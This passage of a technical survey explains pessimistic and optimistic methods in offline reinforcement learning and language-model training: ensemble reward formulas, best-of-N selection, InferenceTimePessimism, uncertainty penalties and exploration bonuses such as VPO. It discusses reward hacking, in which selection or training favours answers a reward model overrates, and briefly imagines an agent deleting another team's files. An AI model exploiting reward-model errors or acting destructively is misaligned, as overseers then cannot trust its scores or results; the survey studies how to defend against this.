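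Pessimism works if the data cover just one good policy well. The penalty on a path with little data can only make the algorithm less likely to take it. A well-covered good path keeps a high lower bound, and any path the algorithm prefers must have a lower bound at least as high. In the tree, the records need to contain one good path often enough to estimate its 20 steps, but the learner does not need to know which path it is.

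For longer tasks, the coverage coefficient of a policy is the largest value, over all situations and actions, of

(how often the policy would reach that situation and take that action) / (how often the data contain it).

If the data never contain an action that the policy would take in some situation, the coefficient is infinite. Requiring a low coefficient for the best policy is much weaker than requiring one for all policies, but the requirement can still fail if the best policy passes through a single step that the data rarely record.

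Data can also cover a good policy without coming from an expert. Suppose that engineers took an action worth 0.8 in 1,000 of 10,000 records and one worth 0.3 in the rest, with the same noise as before. Copying their choices in the same proportions would earn 0.35 on average. If its bounds hold, the LCB algorithm would lose at most 0.17 relative to the better action. The two actions differ by 0.5, so it would pick the better one. Jin and colleagues make the same point about longer tasks, where pessimistic value iteration can outperform the policy that generated its data.

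### What later theory added

The first results left a gap between the number of records that pessimism used and the number that any method must use. According to Chen and colleagues, later work closed it for problems with a finite list of situations. To come within ε of the best policy, a pessimistic planner needs on the order of

*S* C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

records, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case. Here *S* is the number of situations and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The original analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues had the fifth power in place of the third. With γ at 0.9, which makes roughly the next ten steps matter, the improvement is a factor of 100. Much of it came from a better penalty, which takes account of how variable the outcomes after each action are.

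Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, asked why offline learning often works far better in practice than worst-case bounds suggest. Their answer replaces the single coefficient C* with a sum over the steps, situations and actions on the best policy's path. Each contributes, apart from constants and logarithms,

*p* × √(variance / (*n* × *q*)),

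where *p* is the probability that the best policy gets there, *q* is the probability that the policy behind the data did, *n* is the number of recorded episodes, and the variance measures how much the outcome of that action varies. A rarely recorded action matters little if the best policy seldom uses it or if its outcome is predictable. In fully deterministic systems the loss falls in proportion to 1/*n*, rather than 1/√*n*. Yin and Wang prove a nearly matching lower limit for individual problems. They also give a version that assumes nothing about coverage and accounts separately for the situations that the data miss.

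A learner facing a large problem needs more than coverage, because it cannot keep a separate count for every situation. Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps every candidate value function consistent with the data and judges each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. Its guarantee again depends on the coverage of one good policy, but it also assumes that the candidates can represent the true value of every policy the learner considers. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, reports a proof that representing the values of a single policy is not enough. A learner has to evaluate many policies to find a good one, and errors in those evaluations accumulate.

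The size of the penalty also matters, because an excessive one keeps the learner with familiar options for longer than the data justify. Li and colleagues fix the rate at which the probability of overestimating a policy must shrink as the record grows. They then construct the least conservative estimate that meets this requirement, even when the data are a single continuous record generated by an unknown policy. A method can also be pessimistic without an explicit penalty. Some methods estimate a new policy's reward by giving extra weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes recent results in which restraining these weights makes the required penalty the same for every policy, so maximising the estimate also maximises the lower bound.

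Several papers from 2026 study objectives with a KL penalty, as in RLHF. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that pessimism achieves a loss proportional to 1/*n* on the penalised objective when the data cover only the optimal policy, whereas an earlier result at this rate required uniform coverage. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves that a pessimistic planner is minimax optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when the penalty is strong relative to the length of the task. The paper leaves open whether pessimism is necessary in that case. This is a gap in the argument for pessimism, because a strong KL penalty already keeps the policy near the data and may provide some of the same protection.

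Other recent papers change what the learner maximises. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) replaces average reward with a broad class of risk measures and finds that the loss still depends only on the estimation error for the optimal policy. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in longer tasks, where the usual proofs fail because they rely on simple averages. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allows both the mix of situations and the rewards to change after deployment. Coverage must then extend to any situation that could become common, even if it was rare in the data. The paper's method outperformed existing ones in tests that included stroke-trial data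 from countries left out of training.

### How good the chosen policy has to be

The proof for the bandit works with any arm in place of the best one. If the bounds hold, the chosen arm therefore satisfies

*r*(chosen) ≥ the highest value of *r*(*a*) − 2*b*(*a*) over all arms.

Suppose three arms have true means of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, with 10,000, 1,000 and 2 recorded pulls. With δ at 0.05, the penalties are about 0.03, 0.10 and 2.34. Subtracting twice the unrounded penalty from each mean gives 0.43, 0.49 and −3.73, so the learner can count on at least 0.49. More records of the first two arms could raise this figure towards 0.7 but no further, although the best arm is worth 0.95. Jiang and Xie prove the equivalent for large problems, which is that a pessimistic learner performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover. The learner may still fall far short of the best policy overall.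 If the data cover only poor policies, it is guaranteed little more than a poor result.

The guarantee also depends on the recorded rewards reflecting the true reward. Jin and colleagues assume only that the data come from the same environment and reward function that the policy will face, a condition they call compliance. In their analysis of longer tasks, Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function exactly and is uncertain only about what its actions lead to. They say that unknown rewards add only moderate difficulty, which is true if the recorded rewards are the true reward plus noise, but not if the recorded rewards come from summaries like those in the cache example.

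## Pessimism in training language models and choosing their answers

A penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows is of little use for a language model, because almost every answer the model writes is new. Developers need another sign that a score may be wrong. During training, they can check how much the scores from several reward models differ for the same answer. When they select among a finished model's answers, they can limit how far the selection departs from the reference policy or lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar.

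### Deriving a pessimistic reward

Suppose a team trains ten reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random weights. Eight of them score an answer 2 and two score it −1. RLHF needs a single number, and Hahami and colleagues obtain a pessimistic one from the imaginary adversary introduced earlier. Let *p* be the distribution of scores, here 80% on 2 and 20% on −1. The adversary replaces *p* with another distribution *q* and pays beta × KL(*q* ‖ *p*) for the change. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

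min over *q* of [average of *r* under *q* + beta × KL(*q* ‖ *p*)].

The solution takes three steps:

1. Moving a little probability onto a score *r* changes the total at the rate *r* + beta × (log(*q*(*r*)/*p*(*r*)) + 1). At the minimum this rate is the same for every score. Otherwise the adversary could lower the total by moving probability from a score with a higher rate to one with a lower rate.
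2. So log(*q*(*r*)/*p*(*r*)) equals −*r*/beta plus a constant, which means that *q*(*r*) = *p*(*r*) exp(−*r*/beta)/*Z*. Here *Z* is the average of exp(−*r*/beta) under *p*, which makes the new probabilities sum to one.
3. With this *q*, the KL divergence equals −(average of *r* under *q*)/beta − log *Z*. Multiplying it by beta and adding the average of *r* under *q* cancels that average and leaves −beta × log *Z*.

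Written out, this is the effective reward given earlier, −beta × log(average of exp(−*r*/beta)).

With beta at 1, the adversary raises the probability of the score −1 from 20% to 83%, which lowers the average score to −0.50. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.93 gives an effective reward of 0.43. The plain average of the ten scores is 1.4.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Hahami and colleagues report that in 2024 Coste and others proposed three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. All three follow from the formula above.

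As in the cache example, the effective reward is close to the mean when beta is very large and close to the lowest score when beta is near zero. If *m* of *K* members give the lowest score, it is approximately that score plus beta × log(*K*/*m*), which approaches the minimum as beta shrinks. Between these extremes, the formula expands into a series:

mean − variance/(2 beta) + (third central moment)/(6 beta²) − …

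The third central moment is the average cubed difference from the mean, which is negative when a few scores are far below the rest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, so subtracting variance/(2 beta) is exact. For other distributions it is an approximation, and it works well only when beta is large compared with the spread of the scores.

| Beta | Adversary's probability of −1 | Exact pessimistic value | Mean minus variance/(2 beta) | Optimistic value |
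|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | −0.68 | −2.60 | 1.96 |

The sample variance of the ten scores, calculated by dividing by nine, is 1.6. At beta = 0.2 the penalty is 1.6/0.4 = 4, which lowers the mean from 1.4 to −2.6, although no member scores the answer below −1. The result falls below −1 whenever beta is less than 1/3. A normal distribution has no lowest value, so the variance formula allows for scores far worse than any the ensemble produced.

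Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few members give poor estimates of the later terms in the series. Even the variance is typically off by 71% with five members. The exact formula tends to give too high a value in small ensembles, because they may not include a member with one of the low scores that matter most. A team that uses the variance formula with a small beta should at least check whether the result is below the ensemble's minimum.

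### Changing the sign

The optimistic version of the formula is

beta × log(average of exp(*r*/beta)).

Hahami and colleagues derive the optimistic formula by shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero, treating exp(*r*/beta) as the probability that an answer is optimal, and averaging this probability over the ensemble. Replacing the adversary with a helper that moves probability towards high scores, under the same penalty, gives the same formula. At beta = 1, the example answer receives a score of 1.79. Disagreement lowers the answer's score by 0.97 under pessimism but raises it by only 0.39 under optimism, because the two low scores are much further from the mean than the eight high ones.

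The difference is easy to see in the trained policy when the KL penalty in RLHF is as strong as the adversary's. Each score *r* gives a factor, exp(*r*/beta), that multiplies the answer's reference probability. With beta at 1, this factor is 7.4 for each of the eight high scores and 0.37 for each of the two low ones. The optimistic formula uses the ordinary average of these factors, 6.0. Training on the mean score uses their geometric mean, 4.1, and the pessimistic formula uses their harmonic mean, 1.5.

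Suppose all ten models give a second answer a score of 1, so its factor is 2.7 under every rule. Averaging and optimism both raise the probability of the contested answer more than that of the second answer, while pessimism favours the second answer, on which the models agree. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), another method for training language models, also switches between pessimism and optimism by changing a sign.

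The mathematics does not determine which sign to use. Hahami and colleagues choose pessimism to prevent reward hacking, but their paper contains no experiments. None of these formulas can correct a mistake that the whole ensemble shares. If all ten models mistakenly give a padded answer a score of 2, the mean, the minimum and both effective rewards are also 2. Experiments with ensembles have found such shared errors.

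### Why best-of-N gets worse

Best-of-N improves answers without further training. It samples N answers to a prompt from the reference policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. As N grows, accuracy usually rises at first and then falls.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. Correct answers are worth 1, and the reward model scores them 1. Another 0.1% of the time, the model writes a worthless answer that the reward model scores 1.1, perhaps because it is long and confident. All other answers are worth 0 and score 0. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if its N answers include at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which happens with probability 0.999^N − 0.949^N.

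| N | Average score of the returned answer | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 40% |
| 77 | 0.99 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 1.10 | under 1% |

The reward model is right about 99.9% of the answers, but a larger N makes best-of-N more likely to select one that the model overrates. Accuracy peaks at N = 77, while the selected answer's score keeps rising. The best N depends on how common correct and overrated answers are. Developers do not know either figure, and both vary from prompt to prompt.

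### How well any selection method can do

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much of this loss is avoidable. Their analysis uses two quantities. The first, ε², is the reward model's mean squared error over the reference policy's answers. In the example it is 0.001 × 1.1² = 0.00121, so ε is about 0.035. The second, *C*, measures coverage of a comparator, which is a good policy that the developers would like to match. It is the average, over the comparator's answers, of

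(the comparator's probability of the answer) / (the reference policy's probability of the answer).

Suppose a comparator gives only the correct answers and keeps their relative frequencies the same as in the reference policy. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely as under the reference policy, so *C* is 20.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of sampling and selecting answers, and any *C* of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a problem on which the method's loss compared with the comparator is at least

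ε√*C* / 4.

The limit is this large because the reward model's errors may all fall on a fraction 1/*C* of the reference policy's answers. Its mean squared error on those answers can then be *C* times its overall mean squared error, which allows errors of size ε√*C*. If those are the answers the comparator would give, we cannot tell from their scores how good they are. With *C* at 20 and ε at 0.035, the limit is about 0.04. More sampling cannot remove it. The limit is for the hardest problem with these values, so a particular problem may be easier.

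Best-of-N can fall well short of this limit. Apart from constants, Huang and colleagues bound its loss by

*R*max × *C* × log(*R*max/ε²) / N + √(N ε²),

where *R*max is the highest possible reward. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and an overrated answer can receive that full increase. N therefore controls both how widely the method searches and how far it trusts the reward model.

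No choice of N resolves this conflict in general. If ε falls by a factor of ten, the lowest achievable loss also falls by a factor of ten, but the guarantee for best-of-N, even with the best N, improves by a factor of only about 4.6. However, best-of-N with the best N is close to optimal when the largest ratio of the comparator's probabilities to the reference policy's is about the same as the average ratio. This is true in the invented example, where the ratio is 20 for every correct answer.

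### Pessimism at the time of choosing

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two roles of N. It aims for the policy that maximises

expected score − τ × χ²,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. With the paper's scaling, χ² is half of (*C*(policy) − 1), where *C*(policy) is the coverage coefficient of the policy itself.

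This objective ranks policies by a lower bound on their true reward, as the LCB algorithm ranks arms. The average error of the scores under a policy is at most ε√*C*(policy), by a standard inequality. That quantity is never more than τ*C*(policy)/2 + ε²/(2τ). So

true reward ≥ expected score − τ*C*(policy)/2 − ε²/(2τ).

The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises the objective has the highest lower bound. Comparing it with the comparator's lower bound gives a loss of at most

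ε√*C* + τ*C*/2 + ε²/(2τ),

where *C* is again the comparator's coefficient. With τ = ε/√*C*, this is 2ε√*C*, which matches the limit for all methods apart from a constant factor.

The policy that maximises the objective has a simple form. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by

max(0, (score − cutoff)/τ).

The algorithm imitates this policy with samples:

1. It draws N answers from the reference policy and scores them.
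2. It sorts the scores and finds the cutoff at which these multipliers average 1 over the sample.
3. It draws another N answers and considers them one at a time. It accepts each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible multiplier, (*R*max − cutoff)/τ.
4. It returns the first answer that it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw from the reference policy.

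In the example, the recommended τ is about 0.008 and the cutoff is about 0.85. The multipliers are 19 for correct answers, 32 for overrated ones and 0 for the rest. The algorithm always accepts an overrated answer and accepts a correct one 61% of the time. But correct answers are 50 times as common as overrated ones, so about 97% of the answers it accepts are correct. It accepts one draw in 32 on average, so a few hundred draws are nearly always enough. Increasing N further leaves the 97% almost unchanged, whereas it eventually makes best-of-N choose mostly overrated answers.

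The result depends on τ. At τ = 0.5 the penalty is so strong that the method mostly returns ordinary wrong answers and is correct only 14% of the time. At τ = 0.0001 it returns only overrated answers. Huang and colleagues advise developers to tune τ and make N as large as their budget allows.

Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the multipliers grow exponentially with the score. Huang and colleagues report that a KL-regularised policy can fail to achieve the same guarantee whatever the value of beta, and can need on the order of exp(*R*max/beta) samples. With a top score of 1.1 and beta at 0.1, that is about 60,000 samples, while the chi-squared version needs on the order of 11, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

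The experiments support the claim about large N better than the claim about accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models. For the language model Phi-3-Mini, they compared InferenceTimePessimism at its best τ with best-of-N at an untuned N of 8,192, a comparison that favours pessimism. Pessimism did better in 8 of 12 cases, but the margins of error overlapped in all but one. The exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with the smallest reward model, OASST. Best-of-N reduced accuracy in that case by 5.6% compared with the reference policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Huang and colleagues suspect the differences were small because the tasks have right and wrong answers, and in theory tuned best-of-N does well on such tasks.

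### When winning comparisons is the goal

How well best-of-N performs also depends on how developers measure success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the win rate, which is the probability that the selected answer is better than a fresh one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. They assume that the reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly. In this setting, tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and in some constructed problems the chi-squared method does worse by an arbitrarily large factor, even at its best τ.

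The two results are consistent. Best-of-N looks bad on expected reward in cases where a small set of rare answers have very different rewards. Such answers hardly affect a win rate, which measures whether an answer is better but not by how much. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural goal when people supply only comparisons, and they question whether a true numerical reward exists in that case. This defence of best-of-N is reasonable for everyday chat but weaker for an agent, because deleting another team's files and leaving a clumsy summary may each count as one lost comparison.

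Best-of-N still gets worse on this measure if N is too large. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose sampling N answers, keeping the top fraction 1/*M* by score and returning one of those at random. In the invented example with *M* at 20, the top 5% is made up of overrated answers (0.1% of all answers) and correct ones (4.9%), so the chance of returning a correct answer approaches 98% as N grows. The method needs no rejection sampling, but developers must still choose *M*. At *M* = 10 about half the retained answers are ordinary wrong ones, and at *M* = 1,000 nearly all are overrated.

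### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The chi-squared method gives two answers with the same score the same multiplier, even if one looks normal and the other bizarre. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead estimate how uncertain each answer's score is. They adapt an idea from exploration in reinforcement learning, where a "curious" agent earns a bonus for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. Their method, called caution, turns the bonus into a penalty.

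The method uses two networks. The first is the lower part of the reward model, which Yu and colleagues freeze. For each answer it produces a list of numbers, the internal features from which the reward model later computes its score. They train the second, a smaller network called the predictor, to reproduce these features on answers that the language model gave to GSM8K training questions. This step needs no labels or human judgements. The predictor should do well on answers like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones. The penalty is its squared error, so the method selects the answer with the highest value of

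score − weight × (prediction error)².

Yu and colleagues put the score and the penalty on a common scale before combining them. They tested the method with OASST and the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K but also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

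| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K at N = 512, the penalty raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, from 71.5% to 81.1%. Yu and colleagues also report a gain of 15.5%, but that is a relative gain, measured from the reward model's final accuracy to their method's peak. The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K, but accuracy still ends 1.5 points below its peak, although they describe it as improving steadily with N.

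In further tests on GSM8K, final accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% when the penalty's share of the combined score was 0.8, then fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone. When the predictor had to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. Giving the predictor the reward model's full architecture halved its prediction error compared with the simplified versions, but final accuracy was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% against 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer identifies them.

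The paper's theory covers a much simpler setting, in which answers follow a normal distribution and the true reward is a weighted sum of features. The reward model is correct about the features that vary in typical answers and can be wrong only about the others. If the irrelevant features contribute as much variation to the score as the relevant ones, best-of-N achieves 71% of the possible gain at every N, while caution approaches 100% as N grows. The theory shows how the penalty can help, but it does not explain the decline in the experiments, because in this setting best-of-N still improves with N, only more slowly.

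### When the penalty works better without the score

On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, the penalty alone reaches 22.1% accuracy. Adding the reward model halves that to 11.0%, and the reward model alone reaches 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor results to the tasks being much harder than those it was trained on. They say it gives high scores on these tasks to answers that look well reasoned but are wrong.

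Selecting by the penalty alone uses no estimate of the reward, so it is not pessimism in the sense of a lower confidence bound. It returns the most familiar answer, much as the simplest rule for bandits picks the arm with the most recorded pulls, whatever its payouts. This is a sensible fallback when the scores are worthless, but a larger sample then leads to a more familiar answer, not necessarily a better one. On all three tests, accuracy with the penalty alone was slightly lower at N = 512 than at its peak.

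The result also means that a penalty weight chosen on one kind of task may be wrong for another. A weight that works well on GSM8K leaves the reward model with far too much influence on BigBench-Hard. A developer could discover this by checking a sample of answers from the new tasks, but not from the scores or penalties alone. High accuracy on one test does not show that the penalty is calibrated, meaning that it tracks the reward model's actual errors.

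Some of the gain may come more from format than from reasoning. The prompts tell the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, and the predictor learns from answers that often follow this instruction. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 answers is long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moves it to 996th. In another, the penalty moves a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems, where most answers contain the correct result, the penalty helps by filtering out those in the wrong format. A test that accepted correct results in any format would show how much of the improvement remains.

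### Is limiting the whole distribution too cautious?

Yu and colleagues argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative in practice. They say a limit on the whole distribution restricts all unusual answers equally, including those that are unusual because they are better. One of them, Block, also co-wrote the earlier paper on InferenceTimePessimism.

The invented example supports part of this argument. InferenceTimePessimism gives overrated answers a larger multiplier than correct ones because it relies only on scores, and theirs are higher. It protects the user by limiting both multipliers. If the overrated answers look unfamiliar, a penalty of slightly more than 0.1 on each would put them below the correct answers, and the method could then sample any number of answers. But if they look ordinary, the penalty has no effect and accuracy collapses as N grows, as before. Limiting the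 multipliers works in both cases, provided that the reward model's average error is small. Caution can therefore gain more from a large sample, but it protects the user only if the overrated answers look unfamiliar.

Independent tests also find that the chi-squared method stops improving early. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared selection rules on maths, multiple-choice and general-instruction tasks, with N up to 1,024. Best-of-N eventually lost accuracy, while InferenceTimePessimism levelled off and missed gains when the reward model was reliable. The paper calls best-of-N "optimistic", although it uses the scores unadjusted, without raising uncertain ones as a UCB rule would.

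Hsu and colleagues propose adjusting the degree of caution for each prompt. Their analysis puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a number κ to describe how quickly answers become rare near the top. The share of answers within a distance *u* of the maximum is about *u*^(1/κ), so about 10% of answers score above 0.99 when κ is 2, but only about one in 10,000 does when κ is 0.5. Their bounds are better for the chi-squared method when κ is large, because exponential weights then distort the distribution too much. The bounds are better for exponential weights when κ is small, because these weights do more to pick out the rare high scores.

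Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ from the highest scores in each sample and chooses a rule between these two. It reached higher peak accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline of best-of-N. Across 500 prompts from one dataset, the estimates of κ varied widely, which supports their case against using equal caution everywhere. However, the estimates are noisy for samples of fewer than 50 answers, and they depend only on the scores. A rare high score may belong to an excellent answer or to one that the reward model badly overrates, and the shape of the score distribution does not show which.

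## The case for optimism when more feedback can be collected

If developers can ask people about an answer with a suspiciously high score, they can find out whether it is excellent or overrated, and this reverses the argument for pessimism in favor of optimism. An optimistic system tries an option because it might be good, and either gets a good result or collects data that lower its estimate. If a pessimistic system avoids a good option by mistake, it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

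### Mistakes that last and mistakes that don't

Suppose a learner can pull two arms as often as it likes. Arm A has a true mean reward of 0.5 and arm B 0.8, and each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. After one pull of each, A looks better than B about 20% of the time. In this run, A returns 0.6 and B returns 0.3.

A learner that always picks the higher average now pulls A. A's average settles near 0.5, well above B's 0.3, so the learner never goes back to B and loses an average of 0.3 per round compared with pulling B. A pessimist that subtracts 1/√*n* from each average, where *n* is the number of pulls, does no better. Its lower bounds start at −0.4 for A and −0.7 for B, and further pulls of A tend to raise A's bound while B's stays at −0.7.

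The UCB algorithm adds 1/√*n* instead and pulls the arm with the higher total.

| Round | Arm pulled | Payout | A's upper bound afterwards | B's upper bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, then B | 0.6, 0.3 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| 3 | A | 0.4 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| 4 | B | 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| 5 | B | 0.9 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 6 | B | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 7 | A | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 8 | B | 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.17 |

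Pulling A in round 3 lowers A's bound below B's, so the algorithm tries B again, which the other two learners never do. In round 7 it checks A again, finds nothing new and returns to B.

The proof that UCB loses little mirrors the one for the LCB algorithm. If every sample mean is within its margin *b* of the truth, then

*r*(best) ≤ UCB(best) ≤ UCB(chosen) ≤ *r*(chosen) + 2*b*(chosen).

The loss in any round is therefore at most 2*b*(chosen), whereas the LCB algorithm's bound is 2*b*(best). This guarantee is weak if the data are fixed and the chosen arm has few records. But when the learner can collect data, every pull shrinks the chosen arm's margin, so no arm can cause large losses for long. In the example, UCB can pull A only while 2/√*n* is at least 0.3, so it pulls A at most 45 times and loses at most 13.5 in total, compared with about 300 in 1,000 rounds for a learner stuck on A.

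For the bounds to hold over *T* rounds, the margin must include a factor that grows with √(log *T*). The number of wasted pulls then grows with log *T*, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it. If the arms' means can be arbitrarily close, the worst-case total loss grows with √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the worst-case average loss per round.

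*Ballad* (2026) uses such a bonus to decide which language model should write the next candidate in an automated search for better heuristics. Without the bonus, the search would concentrate on whichever model had a high early score and might miss a stronger one. *OLIVIA* (2026) uses a similar bonus to choose an agent's next action. Its bonus depends on the situation and shrinks as data accumulate.

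### What random sampling misses

In each round of online RLHF, the current policy answers new prompts, people compare pairs of its answers, and developers refit the policy to all the comparisons so far. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in the usual algorithms comes mainly from randomness in how the model picks each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers call this passive exploration.

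Passive exploration works badly when the best answer is rare. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer, worth 1, once in 20,000 samples, and all other answers are worth 0. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the excellent answer's relative probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, and so gives it just over half the time. But the policy can't learn to favor that answer until someone compares it with another. If the first 1,000 comparisons use pairs from the reference policy, there is only about a 10% chance that they include it. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, cite a proof that the number of samples passive exploration needs can grow exponentially with 1/beta.

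*LAD* (2026) describes a growing body of research that attributes many of reinforcement learning's failures in language models to insufficient exploration. It adds that many remedies require uncertainty estimates that take a lot of computation.

### Optimism by changing a sign

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, propose a method, VPO, that needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. VPO chooses the reward function *r* that maximises

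log-likelihood of the comparisons + *s* × α × *J*\*(*r*).

The first term measures how well *r* predicts people's choices. *J*\*(*r*) is the highest expected score, after the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve if *r* were true. The constant α sets the strength of the bonus. The sign *s* is +1 when developers can collect more comparisons and −1 when they cannot. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, a plus sign favours one with a high *J*\*(*r*) and a minus sign favours one with a low value.

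Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so training could raise *J*\* by raising every reward by the same amount. Mei and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward under a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero.

Take the answers *a*, *b* and *c* again, with *c* still never compared and the rewards spanning a range of at most 1. Let the calibration policy always answer *a*, so that *r*(*a*) is 0. With enough comparisons of *a* and *b*, the data hold *r*(*b*) near 0.405, but *r*(*c*) can be anywhere from −0.595 to 1. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and beta is 0.5, the sign has this effect:

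| Sign | Fitted *r*(*c*) | Policy gives *a* | Policy gives *b* | Policy gives *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus (optimistic) | 1 | 9% | 21% | 69% |
| Minus (pessimistic) | −0.595 | 28% | 63% | 9% |

The optimistic policy gives *c* often enough for people to compare it with the others. Suppose they do so *n* times. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to *r*(*c*) to zero gives, when the solution lies inside the allowed range,

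predicted win rate of *c* − observed win rate of *c* = *s* × α × (policy's probability of *c*) / *n*.

When α is 10, the optimistic version can overstate *c*'s win rate by up to 50 percentage points after 20 comparisons, but by at most 1 point after 1,000. As in UCB, the bonus is large for answers that people have rarely compared and shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

For language models, Mei and colleagues rewrite the objective so developers can train the policy directly. The bonus then lowers the log-probability of the calibration policy's answers in the online version and raises it in the offline version.

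When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the online version's total regret provably grows with √*T*, apart from logarithms. The offline version's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the comparisons cover a good policy. These are the usual rates for optimism and pessimism. But the online bound also contains the factor exp(2*C* + *C*/beta), where *C* limits the size of the feature weights. With *C* at 1 and beta at 0.1, this factor is about 160,000, so the theorem guarantees little about performance after a realistic number of comparisons.

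In a simulated bandit with ten arms, optimistic VPO lost slightly more than a learner without a bonus in the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. Mei and colleagues also compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a summarisation task with an AI rater, optimistic VPO's results fluctuated more than those of online DPO but ended higher.

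A test with the model Zephyr-7B was less conclusive and gave little reason to prefer VPO over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers to general instructions, VPO's length-adjusted win rate was 22.5% after one round of training and 22.2% after three. DPO's was also 22.2% after three rounds. VPO finished slightly ahead on a second benchmark, with 7.61 points to DPO's 7.46.

### Whether the bonus adds anything

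Li and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, training a reward model with a bonus proportional to *J*\* leads to the same policy as training it without one. Their proof doesn't fix the overall level of the rewards, so training can increase the bonus by raising every reward equally. VPO's calibration rule prevents this, and Li and colleagues accept that the version Mei and colleagues actually run does encourage exploration. Still, the result shows that an objective can look optimistic without changing what the system tries.

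Li and colleagues' own bonus directly lowers the probability of answers that the reference policy often gives. With Mistral-Instruct, the simplest version had a win rate of 81.0% over the starting model, compared with 78.4% for DPO and 78.6% for VPO. The gains were larger when correct answers were rare. Another experiment trained on about 12,000 maths problems, after removing those the starting model could solve within two attempts. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best version of the bonus solved 29% in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 23% for DPO.

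Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue against any bonus. They prove that a learner can use its current best estimates and its total regret on the KL-penalised objective will still grow only with log *T*. The KL penalty makes this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any answer stays within a factor of exp(1/beta) of the reference policy's. Every answer that the reference policy can give therefore remains possible, so the learner continues to test all of them.

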